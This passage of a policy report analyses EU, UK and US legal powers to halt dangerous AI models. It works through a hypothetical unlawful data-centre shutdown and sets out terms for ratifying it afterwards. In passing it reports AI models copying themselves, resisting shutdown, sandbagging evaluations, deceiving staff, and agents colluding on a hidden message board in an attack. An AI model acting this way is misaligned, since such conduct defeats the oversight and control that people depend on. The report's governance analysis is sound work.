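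Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require access to it, including its source code. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the European market or have it withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a provider that disobeys up to three per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

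These powers are clearer than anything in American law, but they suit a regulator that has weeks to act. The provider has a right to be heard, and the Commission cannot cut off electricity or seize a model's weights. The law also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore argue that the Commission has no power over an unreleased model, even if it is the company's most dangerous one.

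Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is far broader. It covers current or imminent emergencies that threaten serious damage to human welfare, including loss of life and disruption to energy, money or communications. The government can then make regulations that do almost anything an act of Parliament could, including confiscating or destroying property without compensation. A senior minister can make the regulations alone if the usual procedure would cause serious delay.

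The regulations must be urgent, necessary and proportionate, and ministers must show that existing laws are too slow or too weak. The regulations may not amend the Human Rights Act, and a court can strike them down. Holding innocent engineers as a precaution would probably violate the right to liberty. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after thirty days even if they do, though ministers can make new ones.

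Parliament's vote here differs from ratification because a refusal ends the power but leaves the official's earlier acts under the regulations lawful. British ministers have still been reluctant to use the power, and did not use it even for Covid-19.

| Measure | United States | European Commission | Britain under the 2004 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Arguable | Doubtful before the model is on the market | Lawful by emergency regulation |
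| Cut power to a data centre | Lawful if the grid is under attack; otherwise arguable at best | No power | Lawful by emergency regulation |
| Seize model weights | Lawful with a warrant; arguable in an immediate disaster; otherwise unlawful | No power, though it can demand access | Lawful by emergency regulation |
| Disable copies at home | Probably lawful with a warrant if they spread by hacking; doubtful if people downloaded them lawfully | Can order a recall from the market | Lawful by emergency regulation |
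| Disable copies abroad | Arguable under American law; may break foreign law | No power | The act does not reach them |
| Detain staff as a precaution | Unlawful | No power | Probably unlawful |

In the United States, the scope of the law is a bigger obstacle than the speed of legal procedures. A president can proclaim an emergency and a judge can issue a warrant within hours, but neither step creates a power that Congress never granted. It may take longer to find out which model is responsible and where it is running. A 2023 order by President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their most powerful models, but President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

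### Too narrow, or already too broad?

Existing powers may be too narrow because Congress granted them with wartime shortages, hostile foreign governments and attacks on the power grid in mind. None of these covers an American company that refuses to stop training a dangerous model in peacetime. Congress might not fill the gap in time, and an official who acted before it did might have no statute to rely on.

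Critics of emergency powers draw the opposite lesson from the same statutes. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, calls the Act a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention, which administrations of both parties have used under an ever wider definition of national defence. Mehra thinks President Trump went beyond the statute when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and that President Biden did too, both in using it to speed up baby formula production and in his reporting rules for AI. She adds that when the Act lapsed before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush issued an executive order that reproduced some of its provisions.

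The Pentagon has already threatened to use the Act against an AI company. In February 2026 it gave Anthropic an ultimatum over the company's limits on military use of its models, threatening to make it supply its technology on the military's terms (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). That use is closer to the Act's purpose than an order to stop a training run would be, so the government may have a better legal argument for forcing a company to provide a powerful model than for forcing it to switch one off.

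Both criticisms are right, because a statute can be a poor fit for a danger and still give an official something to cite. An official who admits he had no authority can no longer rely on the statute, and he loses much of his chance of persuading a court that the law was unclear. The company also has reason to want him to cite a statute, because it is protected from lawsuits by customers and investors if it obeys an order under the Defense Production Act, but may not be if the official openly says he is breaking the law. Its lawyers would therefore press even a candid official to claim a legal power he doubted he had.

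This is a serious problem for Gross's model, which depends on officials admitting that they broke the law. They are most likely to admit it when no statute gives them a plausible legal defense, as with detaining engineers. An official would probably try to stop a training run first, and would likely issue a proclamation citing several statutes rather than admit to acting illegally.

A House bill would extend the Defense Production Act by five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. The limit would not restrain the President much, because he declares national emergencies himself, and the bill's changes to Title I do not settle whether he may stop a training run.

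Congress could instead list the measures it would allow against a dangerous model, set a short time limit and require a judge's approval within days. An official who went further would then find it harder to pretend that the law allowed it. But a president could use the new power to punish a company that had displeased him, and after the Pentagon's ultimatum, AI companies have reason to take that risk seriously.

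## Should an official who breaks the law to avert an AI catastrophe seek ratification, and on what terms?

Suppose an engineer at an AI company calls a deputy secretary in the Department of Homeland Security late one Saturday. An unreleased model seems to be copying its weights from the company's data centre to outside servers. The company's managers think the traffic is a routine backup and refuse to stop it. The deputy secretary has no statute to rely on, because the model is not attacking the power grid, and she has no evidence of a crime to show a judge. She sends federal officers to cut the building's power anyway, including its generators. The officers detain two technicians for three hours, and a hospital group that rents space in the building loses its appointment system for two days. The model stops. Nothing else happens in the following weeks, and the company sues for $200 million.

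The alarm is plausible, because AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Congress could probably ratify the shutdown, since it could have authorised it beforehand. But whether the deputy secretary deserved ratification would be much harder to judge than the case before Parliament in 1766, when anyone could see that the harvest had failed.

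### What do the quiet weeks prove?

The calm weeks after the official acted prove very little about whether the model was really escaping. Nothing would have happened if she had stopped an escape in time, or if the model had only been making a backup. Calm is equally likely in both cases, so a senator who put the chance of a real escape at 10 per cent on the night should not change that figure. It is also possible that a copy got out and is running unnoticed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that tracking down an escaped AI could be very difficult or effectively impossible, especially if it has spread to personal computers.

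Past cases offer little guidance. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) analysed 1,213 reported incidents of harm from AI and found only two in which a system resisted being stopped. Perez adds that a stop that quietly prevented harm is less likely to be recorded in the incident database.

The shutdown may also have been the right decision even if the alarm was probably false. Suppose it cost $200 million and a real escape would have cost $100 billion. On a simple comparison of expected losses, she should act whenever the chance of a real escape is above 1 in 500. But officials who acted at that threshold would cause nearly 500 needless shutdowns for every disaster they prevented. Punishing false alarms would deter shutdowns that Congress ought to want, but forgiving anything that might have prevented a disaster would excuse almost everyone, because a large enough imagined catastrophe can justify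 acting on almost no evidence. Congress therefore has to ask how she estimated the danger and whether a less harmful measure, such as cutting the network connection, would have worked as well.

Some of the harm is permanent whatever Congress decides. Truman could return the steel mills, and the company can turn its computers back on, but nobody can restore the patients' missed appointments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly notes that unplugging a whole data centre hurts other users if it also runs important work unrelated to AI. Perez notes that cutting the power can also destroy or corrupt the logs that investigators need. The fastest way to stop the model may therefore deprive the deputy secretary of her best defence. If she had ordered the weights erased as well, nobody could have examined the model.

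### Who would tell Congress what happened?

Congress would depend for evidence on the company and the executive branch, the two parties with the most to lose. The company has the logs, and it could lose customers and face lawsuits if it admitted that its model had escaped. The executive branch has the record of the engineer's call, any intelligence reports and the deputy secretary's own messages. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that nearly all rely on the regulated company for the facts that would justify a stop. Aviation and railway regulators also rely on companies, but they have institutions for testing what the companies tell them.

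The lawsuit helps a little, because each side has a reason to expose what the other leaves out. Congress had no such help in 2006, when it protected CIA interrogators based on the agency's own inaccurate accounts.

Even an honest first account may be wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early reports described a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Five weeks later, OpenAI and outside investigators published a different account, which Perez summarises. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their own message board, and 700 of them had joined the attack. If Congress had voted on anyone's conduct in the first week, it would have relied on an inaccurate account.

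The closest real case to the hypothetical came a month before that attack. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government's side said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make it a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow, and that the weaknesses it exposed were minor, already known to the government and within reach of rival models.

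Outsiders had no good way to decide who was right, which War on the Rocks blamed on the lack of any trusted process for evaluating such a claim. The government had not published its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. War on the Rocks also reported that a customer had sued on June 23, arguing that no statute authorised the order. The department lifted the controls a week later. Because the government claimed legal authority for the order, it had no breach to admit and nothing to ask Congress to ratify.

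AI may also strengthen the executive branch that asks for approval. In a 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein borrowed the legal scholar Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for AI that nobody can fully explain, used inside agencies whose work is secret. He thinks the president's AI systems may soon assess threats and determine what counts as an emergency. He also imagines a White House that responds to a congressional investigation by sending each voter a different message. A worried parent might read that the inquiry threatens police funding, while a neighbour reads that it is a partisan witch hunt. This is a forecast, though he argues that it requires only technology that exists now or will within a few years. If he is right, re-election would be much weaker evidence of public approval than Gross supposed.

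Congress could also use AI, for example to search millions of log entries, but it would need its own experts and systems. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues from the example of central banks that accountability works only while the overseer can evaluate performance independently. A committee could not do that if it relied on the department's AI to check the department's account.

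### What if the subordinates are AI agents?

The deputy secretary needed officers to cut the power, and they might have refused because they could have been prosecuted or sued. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) points out that an AI agent working for the government would lack this "fear of personal ex post liability". It uses the term "AI henchman" for an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would get its principal into trouble. With AI henchmen, a would-be dictator would no longer need soldiers and civil servants, who might not cooperate.

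Henchmen could also leave victims with nobody to sue, whereas Captain Little's victim recovered his money by suing the captain. In one of the article's examples, an AI agent runs a state prison and deceives the medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his sight. He cannot sue the agent, which is not a legal person, or the state, which is immune. The two technicians might have the same difficulty if an agent had locked the doors on its own initiative.

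O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to use AI agents that refuse illegal orders, at least where the order would violate core constitutional or criminal law. If such agents controlled the switches, the deputy secretary's order might fail, and she could not persuade them by promising an indemnity. The article suggests that an agent might judge legality by predicting how a court would rule, but should not count on persuading the president to pardon it. The same reasoning would rule out counting on an act of indemnity, although the article does not discuss one.

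The proposal does not demand perfect obedience. O'Keefe and colleagues ask when an agent should be able to take actions it predicts may be unlawful, and answer "probably not 'never'", partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. They leave open which laws an agent must follow and whether it must accept the president's interpretation of them. The second question matters a great deal here because, if the agent must accept that interpretation, government lawyers can declare the shutdown lawful, the agent will carry it out, and nobody will admit to breaking the law.

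One compromise, which O'Keefe and colleagues do not propose, is to let the agents refuse but keep a manual switch. Perez recommends manual controls on physical equipment that AI operates, so that bystanders can stop an accident. A manual switch in the data centre would still let someone break the law in an extreme case, but they would have to do it in person and risk the consequences. The switch would be too slow against an attack that takes seconds, and useless if the government had dismissed everyone who knew how to operate it.

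An AI agent might also act before anyone orders it to. Rozenshtein imagines an American military AI that detects an intrusion into the power grid one night and, under standing instructions, disables foreign military networks within three minutes. The president learns of it in the morning. If the counterattack were illegal, no official would have decided that night to break the law, so nobody could explain why it had seemed necessary. Congress would have to hold whoever wrote the standing instructions responsible for the counterattack.

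### Ratify, legislate or obey?

Perez, Rozenshtein, and O'Keefe and colleagues all discuss unlawful or unauthorised action involving AI, but none of them proposes ratification. The argument for it here is this report's own, and applies the older debate to a new kind of case.

Most of them would rather settle the matter in advance. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process for shutting down frontier models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large AI company to shut down a model after a serious incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could challenge the order in a federal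 appeals court within 60 days.

The bill would probably not have helped the deputy secretary. It applies only to companies that already offer the technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so it may not cover an unreleased model. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that a repeat of the Hugging Face attack would not appear to trigger the new power. The order would go to the company, which could owe up to $20 million a day if it refused, but the bill would not let officers cut the power themselves. Perez's proposal fits better because it would allow orders to the firms that run the computers before the harm occurs, if the danger is serious and imminent. As of October, Congress had enacted neither.

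The case for obeying the law without exception is stronger for AI than for a famine. Suspicious behaviour by models may be common, few people can evaluate it, and an official can use an alarm to hurt a company the government dislikes. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, the Secretary of Defense, who was already in a dispute with the company, publicly celebrated. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". *The Captured Exception*, a Substack essay, accused the state of governing AI by prerogative (Locke's word) instead of law. Rozenshtein, writing about presidential power more generally, suggests that disagreement and delay inside the bureaucracy may be what protects the country from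 tyranny.

The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that the president has inherent emergency power over dangerous AI unless Congress overrides him, and that using this power does not necessarily entitle a company to compensation. It distinguishes Truman's seizure of the steel mills because steelmakers were not "developing a potential threat to the existence of the state". That distinction concerns the danger, but Truman lost because Congress had not authorized the seizure. Like Lord Camden's defence of the grain embargo, the argument also treats the official's action as lawful, so there would be nothing to forgive.

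Congress should legislate for the dangers it can foresee, which now include a model that copies itself. Until it does, and wherever the statute does not fit, an official may still have to choose between obeying the law and preventing a catastrophe. People who believe in strict legality will say that the deputy secretary should have left the power on, but they have no reason to want her to hide what she did, and they can ask Congress to refuse ratification. Once she has acted, seeking ratification is better than her alternatives, which are to conceal the shutdown or to claim legal authority she doubts she had.

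### Reporting the shutdown and keeping the evidence

Congress could write the terms of ratification into law before any emergency. It would have to promise officials only a hearing, because promising ratification would amount to granting them the power in advance. Each of the terms below addresses a past failure, though a dishonest official could evade every one.

The deputy secretary should report to Congress in writing within 48 hours, stating that she cut the power without legal authority. Lincoln took more than a year to explain his $2 million advance. Secret details could go in a separate annex, but the admission should be public. If she worked for a governor, she would report to the state legislature. According to *In Event of an (AI) Emergency*, scholars have paid less attention to the legislature's role in emergencies than to the governor's. The delay could be long, since the Texas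 legislature, for example, ordinarily meets only in odd-numbered years.

The easiest way for an official to avoid giving notice is to issue no order, press the company until it switches the model off itself, and then call the decision voluntary. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request and, Perez writes, complied under protest. Congress could make this evasion harder by letting the company, its customers and its employees file the notice themselves.

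She should also preserve the evidence. If there is time, her officers should copy the logs before they cut the power. A court or a neutral laboratory should hold the weights offline, because the model may be dangerous. Her own messages are just as important, because Congress needs to know what she believed when she acted. But an official with something to hide can choose the most destructive way of stopping the model and claim she had no time to do otherwise. If evidence is missing because she used a more destructive method than she needed, Congress should presume that the evidence would have hurt her case. She should be able to rebut that presumption, because it will sometimes be unfair to an honest official who had ten minutes to decide.

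### Investigating and voting

The committees that examined the British government's case in 1818 included ministers and relied on ministers' papers. An inquiry into the shutdown should instead consist of technical experts whom neither the department nor the company chose, and they should have the power to question staff on both sides and examine the weights. They should report separately on what was happening and on what a competent official would have believed that night. They could trace the servers that received the traffic, and run the model again in isolation to see whether it tries to copy itself. If it doesn't, that would not settle the matter, because some models can deliberately underperform during evaluations.

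This term is the most worth funding, but it is also easy to corrupt. Few people understand these systems, and many who do have worked for the company or its rivals. The department could delay the experts' security clearances or narrow their questions until the answer was harmless. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, but Perez notes that these arrangements rest on contracts, not law. Congress would need its own experts, and Rozenshtein suggests reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise it on technical questions.

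Members should then vote separately on cutting the power, holding the technicians and any seizure of records. In 1861 a single resolution covered both Lincoln's new regiments and the Maryland arrests, and it failed even though some senators would gladly have approved the regiments alone. Separate votes would let Congress approve the shutdown and condemn the detention, which seems the likely outcome here. An administration could avoid separate votes by putting one vague clause into a defence bill that members dare not reject, much as Congress did with the soldiers' pay act. Congress could adopt a rule against such clauses, but it could also set the rule aside whenever it wanted.

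A good-faith clause should make the deputy secretary prove that she acted honestly and on reasonable grounds, because she has the records. The British act of 1920 put the burden on claimants. She should have to explain why she did not just cut the network connection, and say whether she had treated similar alarms at other companies the same way. AI makes good faith easier to fake, because an official could ask a government threat-assessment system the same question twenty times and keep only the most frightening answer. The law should require the department to keep every query, although an official could still get around this by using a system outside the government.

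### Paying, ending and refusing

The hospital group and the technicians should receive compensation whether or not Congress forgives the deputy secretary. Compensation should cover lost liberty as well as lost business, unlike under the 1920 act. The company's claim should depend on what the inquiry finds. If the model was escaping, the company should recover little or nothing for losing a system it had failed to control. If the alarm was false, the public should pay, because the order was meant to benefit the public. If an AI agent carried out the order, the law should treat the agent's acts as the government's, so that victims have someone to sue.

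The department could also use compensation to silence the company, offering it a generous settlement or a valuable contract in return for dropping its lawsuit and accepting the department's account. Congress would then lose the one party with both the evidence and a motive to contradict the official. Congress should require the department to publish any settlement, and the inquiry should continue even if the company settles.

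Both the shutdown order and the indemnity need time limits. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* uses the Roman dictatorship, which lasted six months at most, as its example of a power that ended on schedule. A data centre should not stay closed that long. Perez would have a shutdown order expire after a short period unless officials again showed it was necessary, and would require the order to state the conditions for restarting. For the deputy secretary, seven days might be enough, with a judge deciding on any extension. The indemnity should cover only what she did before she reported to Congress. An official who wanted to keep the company closed could declare a new emergency every week, or demand proof that the model was perfectly safe, which nobody could supply. The danger might also last longer than a week if a copy of the model had escaped, so the judge would need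 help from the technical inquiry.

The official must lose something if Congress refuses to ratify her act. Under current law, the United States would probably replace her as the defendant in an ordinary lawsuit over the shutdown, and she might lose nothing. Congress could provide in advance that an official whose act it refuses to ratify loses her post and owes a limited part of the damages, perhaps a year's salary. It could not add a punishment later, because the Constitution forbids retroactive penalties. Congress should also guarantee a vote within about ninety days, which leaves time for an investigation as long as the one into the Hugging Face attack. Without that guarantee, a few senators could ruin an honest official by delaying the vote.

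A president who had wanted the shutdown could still protect her. He could pardon any crime and find her another job, and friends could pay her share of the damages, as Governor Eyre's supporters paid his legal costs. Congress could make the threat more serious by barring her from federal office for some years. If the president himself had given the order, impeachment would probably be Congress's only remedy because of his immunities.
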